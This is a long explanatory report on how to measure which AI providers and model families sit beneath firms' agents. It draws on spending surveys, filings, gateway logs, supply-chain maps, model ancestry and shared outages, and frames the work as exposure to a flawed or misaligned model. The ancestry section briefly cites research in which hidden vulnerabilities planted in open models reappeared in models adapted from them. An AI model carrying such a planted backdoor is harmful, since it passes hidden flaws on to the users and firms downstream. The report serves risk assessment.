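In this example, 99 percent of firms spend most of their money elsewhere. A regulator of small banks would want to know about the 40 percent, but the published share would be 60 percent.

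The heavy spending is mostly on software development. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. SemiAnalysis, which researches the AI industry, estimates that coding brings in more than 70 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's recurring revenue. Menlo's figure is lower, at 44 percent, but its base is different. It is coding's share of what enterprises spend on AI applications ($34 billion of $77.3 billion).

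About $24 billion of that coding money goes to Claude Code and Codex. Menlo counts both as applications, so its API shares of 55, 31 and 9 percent appear to leave them out. Anyone who uses those shares to measure agents could miss two of the most important ones.

If spending is a fair guide, most of the work that firms pay agents to do is in code repositories, test systems and release processes, and much of it happens at a fairly small group of technology companies. A misaligned model would have more opportunities to do harm there than anywhere else. The harm could also spread through the software these companies sell, since a customer such as a bank may run code written by an agent even if it has never bought one itself.

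Spending is a much worse guide to authority outside software, since a refund agent needs few tokens to approve a large payment. This part of the market is also changing fast, with customer support rising from 0.8 percent of Ramp's classified spending in June to 13.3 percent in October. Kharazian expects such work to favour cheaper and faster models, so the leading provider in coding may not lead there.

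### What company filings add

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is the strongest evidence available on one provider's income. It contains the company's draft prospectus. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States has to publish its accounts, and investors can sue if they contain serious misstatements, whereas survey respondents face no such penalty for a careless answer. The document is preliminary, however, and the Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't vouch for its accuracy.

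Anthropic's filing provides a check on the surveys. An amended version shows revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to SaaStr, or about $68 billion a year. Menlo estimates that in September enterprises were paying Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined $122.7 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would be about 55 percent of that. This is close to Menlo's API share, but partly by luck, because Anthropic's revenue also includes sales to consumers and of its own applications. Still, if the filing had shown revenue of $20 billion a year, it would have cast serious doubt on Menlo's estimate.

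Filings can also show how much a provider depends on particular customers. 许 reports, citing the prospectus, that two unnamed customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. A survey would probably have missed this, since each customer would be at most one respondent among hundreds. If either customer builds its own products on Claude, thousands of organisations could be running agents on the model through a single contract, without appearing in Anthropic's accounts.

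The prospectus also gives some sense of how unevenly people use agents within firms. Users of Anthropic's enterprise product who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, while the top 5 percent of those who did cost roughly 20 times as much.

Calculating a company's market share requires comparable figures from its rivals, so a filing from one company isn't enough. OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its own public offering until 2027. Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes accounts, but Gemini sales are only part of the vast business they cover. Even comparable revenue figures would need adjusting. SemiAnalysis estimates that businesses supply more than 90 percent of Anthropic's revenue but only about 60 percent of OpenAI's, so comparing the totals would exaggerate OpenAI's share of the enterprise market.

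### A checklist for judging a share figure

1. Do the figures add up to about 100 percent? If the total is well above that, they are adoption rates and can't go into a concentration index.
2. What is it a share of? Check whether the total includes subscriptions, models bought through a cloud company and the providers' own agents.
3. Did anyone see the money? Payment records and audited accounts show actual transactions, whereas a survey relies on what people remember or are willing to estimate.
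4. Who is missing, and how large would that group have to be to change the leader? A rough calculation, like the one for the startups above, is usually enough.
5. Is the lead bigger than the margin of error? With fewer than 200 respondents, a gap of less than about 10 points between the top two often means nothing.
6. When did people answer? In a mid-2026 survey, Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* found that 36 percent of the largest companies, and 49 percent of the others, might replace a main AI platform within a year. A share from last year may describe a market that no longer exists.
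7. Has the method changed since the previous figure? If "usage" has become "spending", some of the trend may be an artefact.
8. How much of the total comes from the biggest buyers? Ask for the shares with the top 1 percent of customers removed.
9. Does the publisher gain if one provider looks strong? If so, look for a figure from someone with no stake, or with the opposite one, and find out which choices account for the difference.
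10. Does the source show what the agents can do? If not, label the result as a share of customers or spending.

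## Estimating shares from traffic through model gateways

A model gateway connects its customers to many models through one account, and a customer can switch models by changing a name in its code. The gateway's logs show which model handled each request, whereas surveys and payment records show which companies a firm buys from. The most widely quoted figures come from the gateways run by OpenRouter and Vercel.

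Gateway counts are precise for the traffic they cover, but it is much harder to know what they imply about traffic that bypasses gateways.

### What a gateway records

Suppose the hospital's scheduling agent reaches its model through a gateway. The agent sends a request that names the model and includes a *key*, a code that identifies the customer's account. The gateway checks the key, picks a host that runs the model, forwards the request and returns the answer. OpenRouter, one such gateway, charges roughly 5 percent of what the customer spends on tokens, according to Sacra's *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*.

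The gateway also adds an entry to its log. Going by the fields that OpenRouter's *Understand your AI usage* and OpenRouter's own research describe, an entry might look like this:

| Field | Example | What a measurer can calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An exact version | Shares by version, family and provider |
| Host | A cloud company | Shares by host |
| Input tokens | 24,000, of which 22,000 repeat earlier text | Volume, with or without repetition |
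| Output tokens | 300 | Volume |
| Price | $0.02 | Shares of spending |
| How the answer ended | With a tool call | A rough share for agents |
| Key | The hospital's scheduling software | Number of customers, and which of them run agents |

A gateway may reroute a failed request, so share estimates should count the model that answered rather than the one the customer requested. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* (2026) found that 3.5 percent of requests succeeded only after being rerouted.

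The host field in gateway records could supply information that surveys lack, but little of this data is public. Vercel's *AI Gateway Leaderboards* (2026) gives daily percentage shares for models and their developers, but only an all-time ranking for hosts. Vercel also calls the host the "provider" and the developer the "lab", which makes its tables easy to misread.

The biggest gap is that these fields don't show what a tool call did, so looking up an appointment and deleting it can leave identical entries.

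### A picture of 2025

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study of gateway traffic, covering more than 100 trillion tokens. The researchers, who worked at OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, analysed OpenRouter's records of billions of requests, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. They did not see the text of any prompts or answers.

OpenRouter ran about 0.25 percent of prompts and answers through an automatic classifier to find out what people were using the models for. The classifier read up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and assigned a topic, such as programming or role-playing games. The researchers received only the topics. OpenRouter gave a discount to customers who agreed to share their data for this purpose, so the sample may overrepresent people who care about price.

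Over the year, closed models from outside China handled an average of 70 percent of weekly tokens. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0 percent and other open-weight models 13.7 percent, and together they handled about a third by late 2025. Programming grew from about 11 percent of tokens to more than half. But more than half of the tokens on open-weight models went to role-play, such as interactive stories, and a model can produce trillions of those tokens without the authority to take actions such as issuing refunds.

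Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge several limits. OpenRouter's prices and selection of models influence what its customers choose. Many people run small models on their own machines, and gateways don't record that use. The topic data begin only in May 2025, and the location data depend on billing addresses. One chart of programming by provider leaves out xAI because people used its models heavily while they were free.

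These shares are now out of date. OpenRouter carried 7.18 trillion tokens in the week to 24 November 2025 and 210 trillion, about 29 times as many, in the week to 22 November 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Most of the 2026 tokens went to models that didn't exist a year earlier.

### Two leaders on one platform

In that week of November 2026, two versions of V4.1 Flash, a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ranked first and second on OpenRouter. Together they handled about 80.5 trillion tokens, or 38 percent of the total. DeepSeek's full share may be higher, because the published ranking lists only nine models and the unlisted models together handled almost as many tokens as those two.

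Shares look different when measured by spending. 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of spending on software implementation on OpenRouter, more than twice the share of the runner-up, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Software implementation is the platform's largest category by spending but makes up only 16.2 percent of the total, so Opus's share of it is about 3.6 percent of all spending on OpenRouter. This figure excludes spending on Opus in other categories.

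One platform can have two leaders because prices vary so much:

spending share = token share × (the model's price per token ÷ the average price per token)

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) shows that shares of tokens and shares of spending differed widely in July. Anthropic handled 29.8 percent of tokens at about 2.2 times the average price, which gave it 65.1 percent of spending. An earlier DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, handled nearly a fifth of tokens at a sixteenth of the average price, so it accounted for about 1 percent of spending. Vercel calculates spending from list prices and ignores discounts, so its figures are token counts weighted by price rather than records of payments.

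The most useful figure for estimating delegated authority is a model's share of tokens within one kind of work where agents have real power, such as issuing refunds. Total tokens are a poor measure because they count role-play together with refunds, and total spending is a poor one because it gives more weight to expensive models.

Vercel publishes some of these figures. In April 2026, Anthropic's models handled 71 percent of the tokens used by back-office agents and took 87 percent of the spending, so its lead there clearly doesn't come from high prices. The two measures differ more in coding, where DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the tokens in July while Anthropic received more than 80 percent of the spending. Token share is the more relevant measure of exposure to a flaw in DeepSeek's models, because code can do as much damage when it comes from a cheaper model.

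Vercel argues that customers pay more per token for work where mistakes are more serious. That is plausible, but its figures for back-office work conflict. In the April data, this work accounts for 15 percent of tokens and 6 percent of spending, which would make it unusually cheap. With the July data, Vercel describes it as still the most expensive work per token, and its share of spending is about two and a half times its share of tokens. That is almost exactly the inverse of the April ratio, so Vercel probably swapped the two April numbers. Anthropic's large share of back-office tokens also suggests a mistake, because its tokens cost more than twice the average in April.

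### How quickly the shares change

In April 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together took 94 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway. By July, the four largest closed-model developers had 89 percent between them, after at least 93 percent in each of the previous seven months. The difference went mostly to open-weight models:

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
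|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
| August | 56% | 14% |

The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). If Vercel still defined the category as four Chinese developers, as it had in July, then all other developers together accounted for 86 percent of spending in August, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI combined for at most that much. In October, heise online (2026) reported that open-weight models had passed 70 percent of tokens.

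Spending therefore became somewhat less concentrated, although Anthropic still had about two-thirds of it in July. Measured by tokens, the main change was that DeepSeek replaced Google as the leader. Google fell from 38 percent in April to 10.7 percent in July, while DeepSeek rose from less than 1 percent to a quarter. A regulator who relied on April's token shares in July would have focused on Google and overlooked DeepSeek. Anyone can avoid this by downloading Vercel's daily shares, which go back to October 2025, and dating every figure.

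### How much of the traffic comes from agents

One way to identify agents is to look for requests that end in a tool call, since the software making them is probably acting as an agent. By this test, agents accounted for 22.2 percent of requests and 58.9 percent of tokens on Vercel in April 2026, up from 11.4 and 31.6 percent six months before. These requests used about five times as many tokens on average as requests that didn't end in a tool call. Vercel concludes that they used about 2.6 times as many as the rest, but that figure compares them with the average of all requests.

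The share of requests to Anthropic's models on OpenRouter that ended in a tool call also rose, from under 5 percent to over 25 percent in a year, according to SaaStr's *The real data on AI agents*. Tool use is an imperfect sign of agency, as Johnston and colleagues warned. Counting requests that end in a tool call also misses the last request of an agent's job, when the agent just reports what it has done.

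OpenRouter also classifies whole keys, labeling each one every month as human, mixed or agentic. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agentic keys generated 76 percent of the 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, up from 8 percent a year earlier.

Another count from OpenRouter's data gives agents a higher share of tokens. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* (2026) reports that agents use nearly five times as many tokens as humans, which works out to just over 80 percent of their combined total.

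The mixed keys could explain the difference. If agentic keys account for 76 percent of tokens and human keys for about 16 percent, the ratio is nearly five to one and mixed keys account for the other 8 percent. Leaving out the mixed keys raises the agents' share to 76 ÷ 92, or 83 percent. The counts may also cover different months, which matters because the share is rising fast.

Both counts exaggerate how much agents do, because an agent usually resends its whole history to the model at each step. Suppose an agent begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions and records, and each step adds 1,000 more. Over 20 steps it sends 390,000 tokens, of which only 29,000 are new. Doubling the number of steps to 40 roughly triples the total, to 1.18 million.

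Hosts *cache* (store) text that agents send repeatedly so that they don't have to process it again, but gateways still count it each time. More than 85 percent of agents' tokens on OpenRouter come from cached prompts, according to PPC Land. A model that does a job in many small steps can therefore have a much larger token share than one that does the same job in a few. Anyone with access to the logs can reduce this distortion by removing the cached tokens or counting tool calls instead.

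### Who uses a gateway

Gateway customers are not a fair sample of large firms. 岳 reported that open-weight models had 19 percent of US enterprises' token use in September 2026, but on Vercel they already had 56 percent in August. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI had about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models, but it had 12 percent of spending on Vercel three months after the survey was published. Differences in definitions explain some of these gaps, but the gaps are too large for that to be the whole explanation.

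Shares of gateway traffic can misrepresent the wider market, most obviously because so much traffic goes elsewhere. According to Yicai Global, OpenRouter's data exclude providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that firms run themselves. The data therefore leave out the many large enterprises that buy models through a cloud company. Tunguz (2026) warns in *Model release exhaustion* that the rankings are biased because they omit requests sent directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

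SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage* puts OpenRouter at roughly 1 percent of the world's model use when OpenRouter expected to carry 28 trillion tokens a week. Its traffic has since grown more than sevenfold, but use elsewhere has grown too. If a gateway carries 1 percent of all tokens and a model processes 38 percent of the gateway's tokens, the model's overall share could be from 0.4 to 99.4 percent. Even if the gateway carried 10 percent, the range would be 3.8 to 93.8 percent.

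Narrowing that range requires assuming that customers who don't use the gateway behave like those who do. Aubakirova and colleagues assume this when they call OpenRouter a "representative lens" on global use, citing its scale and diversity. But scale and diversity don't help much if people's reasons for choosing a gateway also affect which models they choose.

There is good evidence that gateway customers switch models more readily than other firms. Gateways appeal to customers who want to compare models and switch between them, and on Vercel switching takes one line of code. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that by November, most traffic on Vercel ran on models less than two months old. A bank that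 takes months to approve a model for refunds can't switch that quickly. A firm that is happy with one provider also has little reason to use a gateway, so gateway data probably overstate how many models a typical firm uses.

A few heavy users can also dominate the token count. Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026) shows that, in data up to mid-November 2026, nine of the ten models used by the most teams on Vercel came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index July 2026* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the company's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, yet these models handled 29 percent of all tokens. Much of the cheap traffic probably comes from a small number of teams.

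Free models distort the count further. Suppose a model has half of all paid tokens, then a rival releases a free model that attracts a quarter as many tokens as all the paid models combined. The first model's share falls from 50 to 40 percent, although nobody has stopped using it. The share may rise again when the free offer ends.

Using several gateways helps because they attract different customers. OpenRouter is a marketplace for hundreds of models, Vercel serves developers who already build apps on its platform, and Kong sells large firms a way to control their internal use of AI. The data company Databricks publishes an index based on thousands of enterprises, which should be a better guide to large firms. But its charts of individual providers include traffic sent to outside companies, while its comparison of closed and open-weight models covers only models that Databricks hosts, so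 a reader can't combine the two into one set of shares.

Gateway data are therefore better for measuring changes in shares than the shares themselves. DeepSeek's rise on both gateways is strong evidence that cheap open-weight models became good enough for a lot of work in 2026, but weak evidence that DeepSeek runs a third of the world's agents.

### What providers would have to disclose

Most of the missing information is in the records of the providers and the cloud companies that sell their models. To calculate shares for the whole market, a measurer would need these monthly totals from each of them:

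1. **Tokens for each model version**, with cached input listed separately.
2. **Tool calls**, divided into those that only read information and those that change something.
3. **Actions taken without human approval**, using one definition for all companies.
4. **Free and paid use**, so that a promotion doesn't look like a change in dependence.
5. **Sales channel**, meaning direct, through a cloud or through a gateway. OpenRouter lets customers use keys they bought from a provider, so the same request can appear in both companies' totals.

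The totals have to be absolute numbers. If a model has 40 percent of the tokens on a gateway that carries 10 trillion and 10 percent on one that carries 90 trillion, its combined share is 13 percent, but someone who saw only the percentages might average them and get 25. Vercel publishes only shares, so its data have this problem. Providers may not want rivals to see their volumes, but a statistics agency could collect them in confidence and publish only the combined shares.

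Developers of open-weight models couldn't supply most of these numbers, because they don't see what happens on other companies' machines. The companies that host the models would have to report them instead. That would still leave out firms that run the models on their own computers, and a survey is probably the only way to cover those.

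## Tracing the models and clouds beneath AI products

Gateway logs record which model answered each request, but most firms buy finished products and never see these logs. Their invoices show only who sold the product. To find out which models and clouds its agents depend on, a firm has to trace each product back through its suppliers, and it may find that several products depend on the same model.

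Suppose a firm uses HubSpot to manage its customers, IBM for consulting and Microsoft for office software. Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's agents support only OpenAI's models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, and that Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology in its own products. If the firm also buys a support chatbot and a coding tool from two start-ups that use GPT, its five vendors may all depend on one model family, and none of them had a reason to ask which models the others used.

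### Five steps from products to a dependency graph

1. List every product that can take an action. Purchase records miss some of these, so the list should also draw on sign-in logs and on the applications that have permission to change the firm's data.
2. Find each product's default model, which handles requests unless someone changes a setting, and any fallback that takes over when the default is unavailable. Include models that plan the work or check it. HubSpot's agents, for example, use Meta's PurpleLlama safety tools as a protective layer, so a full trace of that product leads to two companies.
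3. Find the host of each model, including the fallback. A fallback on the same cloud doesn't help when the cloud fails.
4. Record what is undisclosed. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something doesn't exist. A blank cell could mean either.
5. Combine the links into a *dependency graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each host to the models it runs and from each model to the products that use it. Label every arrow with its role (default, fallback or checker), its date and the evidence for it.

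Suppose the hospital from the first section now has five AI products from five vendors, and that the trace produces this:

| Product | Default model | Fallback | Host | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment agent | Family A | Older version of A | Cloud X | Vendor's written answer |
| Billing agent | Family A | None | Cloud X | Contract |
| Staff helpdesk agent | Family A | Family B | Cloud Y | Administrator's settings |
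| Coding assistant | Family B | Family A | Cloud Y | Product documentation |
| Records assistant | None found | None found | Cloud X | Subprocessor list |

No vendor supplies more than a fifth of the products, but family A is the default model for three of the five, and for four if the records assistant also uses it. Its share by number of products is therefore between 60 and 80 percent. Leaving out the records assistant would give a single figure of 75 percent, but this assumes that its undisclosed model follows the same pattern as the others. The hospital can then weight the products by its chosen measure, such as the value each agent may commit, instead of counting them equally.

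The hospital can see what a failure would do by removing one item from the graph and checking which products still have a working path. If family A becomes unavailable, the appointment and billing agents stop, and perhaps the records assistant, while the helpdesk agent switches to family B. If Cloud X fails, the appointment, billing and records products all stop.

The rule is different for misalignment, because a fallback adds exposure instead of removing it. The coding assistant normally runs on family B but switches to family A whenever B is down, and any flaw in A then affects the hospital's code too. An outage of family A would stop two or three of the products, but a flaw in it could affect four or five.

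### Which documents to use

The easiest document to get is often the vendor's *subprocessor list*. Under European data protection law, a vendor that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation before passing it to another company, so many vendors publish a list of these companies. If the list includes OpenAI with the purpose "AI features", OpenAI is probably a provider for the product. Vendors must also tell customers about planned changes, so old notices can show when a product switched supplier.

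Subprocessor lists name companies, though, not models. A vendor that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may list only Amazon, and one that runs an open-weight model on its existing servers may have nothing to add.

A *software bill of materials*, which lists the components inside a program, can reveal a model file that ships with the product. For a model that runs on someone else's computers, it may show only the code that makes the connection. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that the Linux Foundation has proposed for AI, which tracks a system's direct dependencies. Someone would still have to trace the dependencies of those dependencies.

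| Document | What it can establish | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Subprocessor list | Which outside companies handle customers' data | Which model, and in which product |
| Product documentation and settings | The default model and the available alternatives | Fallbacks that take over without notice |
| Software bill of materials | Components and model files inside the product | Which model answers over an API |
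| Model documentation | The base model and some of the training data | Whatever the developer keeps private |
| Incident reports | Which services failed together, and sometimes why | The name of the host |
| Company filings | Large contracts for computing power | Which model runs in which building |

No single document traces the whole path from an AI product to the data center where its model runs. A firm with enough bargaining power can ask its vendors to state in the contract which model versions act on its behalf, what replaces them in an outage, where each one runs, and how much notice the firm will get before any of this changes.

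### Thirty agents and three model families

In the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues did part of this tracing from the outside. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then screened them. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision (at least level 2 on the scale of autonomy described earlier), pursue goals over several steps, use tools to change things and handle vague instructions. It also had to pass one of three tests of importance, such as heavy public interest or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and be a general-purpose product that the public could use without engineering skills.

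Thirty agents qualified. Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each, using only public information, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They settled disagreements over 37 of the 1,350 entries by discussion. They also gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

The index's summary that "nearly all" of the 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families is slightly overstated. Five of the agents come from companies incorporated in China, and the index reports that Chinese developers run their own models. If all five agents use their developers' own models, at most 25 of the 30, or 83 percent, rely on the three families. Some of those 25 are the model providers' own products, such as ChatGPT Agent.

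The nine agents that let customers choose among providers reduce the risk of lock-in, but the index doesn't report which models customers choose. If most customers keep the default model, these agents are as dependent on it as agents that offer no choice are on theirs.

A bigger limitation is that the index counts products, not use, so the finding doesn't show market share. The index also leaves out agents that companies build for themselves and specialised agents, such as those that only write code or analyse legal documents, so the hospital's appointment agent wouldn't qualify. It describes the market on 31 December 2025, before the surge in open-weight models on gateways in 2026.

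It is still good evidence that a buyer who picks several leading agents at random will probably get fewer model families than products. Anyone measuring concentration can also look up the models behind these 30 agents and add figures on how much a particular firm or sector uses each one.

### A map of reported relationships

Cen and colleagues tried to map the whole AI supply chain, a much larger task. They started from 36 providers of foundation models, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI, and searched Google month by month from November 2022 for news of each one's deals and partnerships. They then used a language model to extract relationships, such as who supplies, funds or owns whom, from some 13,000 documents. The dataset runs to October 2026 and covers about 9,700 organisations.

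The extraction seems fairly reliable. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and fully confirmed 45. One had the wrong status, and they couldn't check the other four against a source. Incomplete coverage is a bigger concern, because private contracts don't appear in public documents, and a search that starts from model providers finds most of its links near them. After the researchers merged repeated reports from the same month, about 80 percent of the links were supported by only one document.

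Links in the dataset can also be out of date, because each records a relationship as it stood when the source document appeared. In a small tree of companies that get models from OpenAI, one outdated link describes Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, while another shows OpenAI serving its models through Google Cloud. Anyone building a dependency graph from these data needs to check the dates first.

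The paper's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for links that involve AI models is the figure most open to misuse, because it could be read as showing a very competitive market, while Menlo estimates that three providers take 95 percent of enterprise spending on model APIs. The HHI, which is the sum of squared shares, is 0.036 on a scale where 1 means a monopoly, or 360 on the 10,000-point scale. This is equivalent to 27.6 companies of equal size.

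The two figures measure different things. In the supply chain map, a company's share is its fraction of all reported relationships, with each relationship counted once for every month it appears. A small pilot project counts as much as a billion-dollar contract, and a deal that stays in the news for five months counts five times. The map omits customers that sign up online without a press release.

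The map also includes customers as well as suppliers, which pulls the index down. The paper's description suggests that each relationship counts towards both companies in it. If so, imagine a monopolist that supplies models to 1,000 customers, each with one reported relationship. The monopolist is on one side of every relationship, so it has half of the total, and the customers share the other half in tiny pieces. The index is then about

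0.5² = 0.25

which is equivalent to four equal companies, in a market with only one supplier. A score of 0.036 among 1,204 companies is therefore compatible with heavy dependence on a few providers. Cen and colleagues themselves expect that weighting companies by revenue would show more concentration.

They also conclude that concentration has been rising. Two of their measures support this, as inequality between companies has grown and so has the share of relationships that involve the top tenth. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also trended upwards, which means concentration measured by the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when many new companies join with one or two links each, because the newcomers make the distribution more unequal but also slightly reduce the largest companies' shares of the total.

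The map is more useful for finding dependencies than for measuring them. Each entry links to the document behind it, so an analyst can search for a vendor, see which model providers it has dealt with, and confirm the connections that matter. Missing relationships are less of a problem here than in an index, because the analyst can also ask the vendor.

### Following models back to their ancestors

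Even a graph that is complete down to the host can treat two closely related models as separate. For example, two vendors might sell "proprietary" models, one for medicine and one for billing, that both began as the same open-weight model and were trained a little further. Ancestry tracing follows each model back to the models and data its developer used to build it.

Hong and colleagues traced dependencies by hand for 15 model families with technical reports from 2023 to 2025. They defined 13 kinds of dependency, such as adapting another model's parameters, training on text that another model wrote, or using another model to filter data. They followed each path until they reached a website, an API, another foundation model or something undisclosed. They recorded 2,778 dependencies among 1,161 models, datasets and other items, some of them nine steps away from the finished model.

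A model may depend indirectly on another model that its developer tried to avoid. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of Llama's licence. But they used the dataset OpenThoughts3 in training, which contains questions from another dataset, Big-Math. Llama 3.1 had rewritten some of those questions. Someone who looked only at OLMo 3's immediate sources would have missed the connection.

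Model maps are also easy to misread because developers of closed models disclose much less about their training. OLMo 3's map contains 681 items and Claude 4's only 56, but that doesn't mean Claude 4 has fewer ancestors. The best-documented models will appear to have the most links, so a regulator who measured risk by the number of links would penalise openness.

The type of dependency matters more than the number of dependencies. Copying a model's parameters can also copy its flaws. Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers planted hidden vulnerabilities in Qwen and Llama models and then found them in models adapted from these. Training on another model's output can also pass on mistakes. Claude 4 repeated hallucinations from Claude 3 because its training data included the older model's output. Using a benchmark to test a finished model also counts as a dependency, but it doesn't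 change the model's parameters.

It seems reasonable for a concentration measure to group models adapted from the same parameters into one family. Weaker links, such as a shared training dataset, are better recorded as possible connections until someone tests whether the models behave alike. Open-weight models may also depend on the big providers more than they appear to. Developers used closed models somewhere in the ancestry of every family except Mistral 7B, and OpenAI's models and data appear especially often.

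Grouping models by ancestor can greatly shorten a long list. Of 109,211 catalogued models, 90 percent descend from 161 *roots*, or original models, an average of about 610 descendants per root. A firm that compares dozens of models in such a catalogue may be choosing among a handful of originals. But these figures again count models rather than measure their use. Many of the descendants may have hardly any users, and a single root could be behind most of the agents in one industry.

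### Outages as natural experiments

An outage can reveal an undocumented dependency. If the hospital's records assistant fails within minutes of a fault at the provider of family A, and recovers when the provider does, it probably runs on A. The hospital can test this by comparing each product's error log with the times in the provider's incident reports. A product that keeps working may still depend on the failed model, because a fallback may have taken over.

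Measuring concentration also requires knowing which layer failed in an outage, and the symptoms often don't reveal it. Users of ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API had errors on two days in the same week of July 2026. OpenAI (2026) traced the outage of 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which it didn't name. The provider's automatic defences against cyberattacks then caused a second wave of disruption, and full recovery took 6 hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) blamed the outage of 25 July on its own configuration update, which disrupted a service that handles logins and other functions.

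The first outage should be recorded in the graph as a fault at the host, and it could have affected other companies that use the same host. The second was a fault at OpenAI, so customers who reach GPT models through another company's cloud may not have noticed it.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

Six weeks later, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. The table combines the outage times and causes given in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

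| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Cause, according to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

All three services were failing at once for about 34 minutes, long enough that the usual precaution of having a second provider did not protect some firms. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, points out that developers who lost one coding agent found the obvious alternatives down too.

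Early reports relied partly on Downdetector, Ookla's outage tracker. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) cited it for the claim that all three services were down. Downdetector collects reports from users, so it can detect a problem before the company confirms it. But the number of reports also depends on how many users a service has and how readily they complain, and the reports can't establish the cause. Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini that morning, but CircleID found no matching incident in Google's service history.

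Each company has now given some explanation, but no one has confirmed a common cause. OpenAI's routing error looks separate. People who couldn't reach Claude or Grok may have moved to ChatGPT and added to its load, but OpenAI has published nothing to suggest that.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents computing power from the company that runs Grok. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock-market filing, which describes agreements from May 2026 that give Anthropic capacity at two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II, for $1.25 billion a month. In the September outage, Claude's errors began within about seven minutes of Grok's, and SpaceXAI later apologised to its "impacted compute partners".

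This makes a shared fault in Memphis plausible but not certain. Anthropic didn't say whose infrastructure had failed, and the two companies may not use the same buildings. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX rented out the first Colossus site after having trouble connecting it to its other data centres. Even if the companies use separate buildings, they could still share a fault, because neighbouring sites can depend on the same power supply or network.

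The overlap itself is weaker evidence than it seems. If each provider has λ outages a year, each lasting a fraction *d* of a year, and they occur independently at random times, the expected number of overlaps per year is

two given providers: 2λ²*d*

three given providers: 3λ³*d*²

How often outages at different providers would overlap by chance depends heavily on the assumptions, so the contracts and the companies' own reports are much better evidence than the timing. If each provider had two three-hour outages a month at random times, any given pair would overlap about once in two and a half years, and any given trio about once in 200 years. If outages occurred only in the busiest quarter of the week, when traffic is heaviest and engineers are making changes, a given trio would overlap about once in 13 years. Four large providers form four possible trios, so one of them would overlap about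 every three years.

The outages are also not evidence of whether the three models share flaws from training, because none of the stated causes lay in a model. Cornelißen reports that seven versions of Claude had errors at once, which suggests a fault in the systems that serve them. OpenAI listed ChatGPT and Codex as affected that morning, so vendors that use its API may have had no trouble. The outage of 23 July, which did affect the API, is a better test of those vendors' dependence on GPT.

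Anthropic's reliance on SpaceX may also have grown since it signed the first agreements. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) report in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that Anthropic's October filing describes two agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. A firm that keeps Grok as the fallback for an agent that runs on Claude should therefore connect both models to SpaceX's data centres in its graph. It should mark any building they share as unconfirmed until one of the companies says where each model runs.

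## Calculating a concentration index and reading it

Tracing agents to their models and choosing a weight produces a list of shares. Four summary figures make these lists easier to compare. The table applies them to Menlo Ventures' estimates of each provider's share of US enterprise spending on model APIs in September 2026: 55 percent for Anthropic, 31 percent for OpenAI and 9 percent for Google.

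| Measure | How to calculate it | The question it answers | Menlo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | The biggest percentage on the list | How much could a flaw at one supplier reach? | 55% |
| Top-three share | The three biggest percentages added together | How much would a regulator cover by examining three companies? | 95% |
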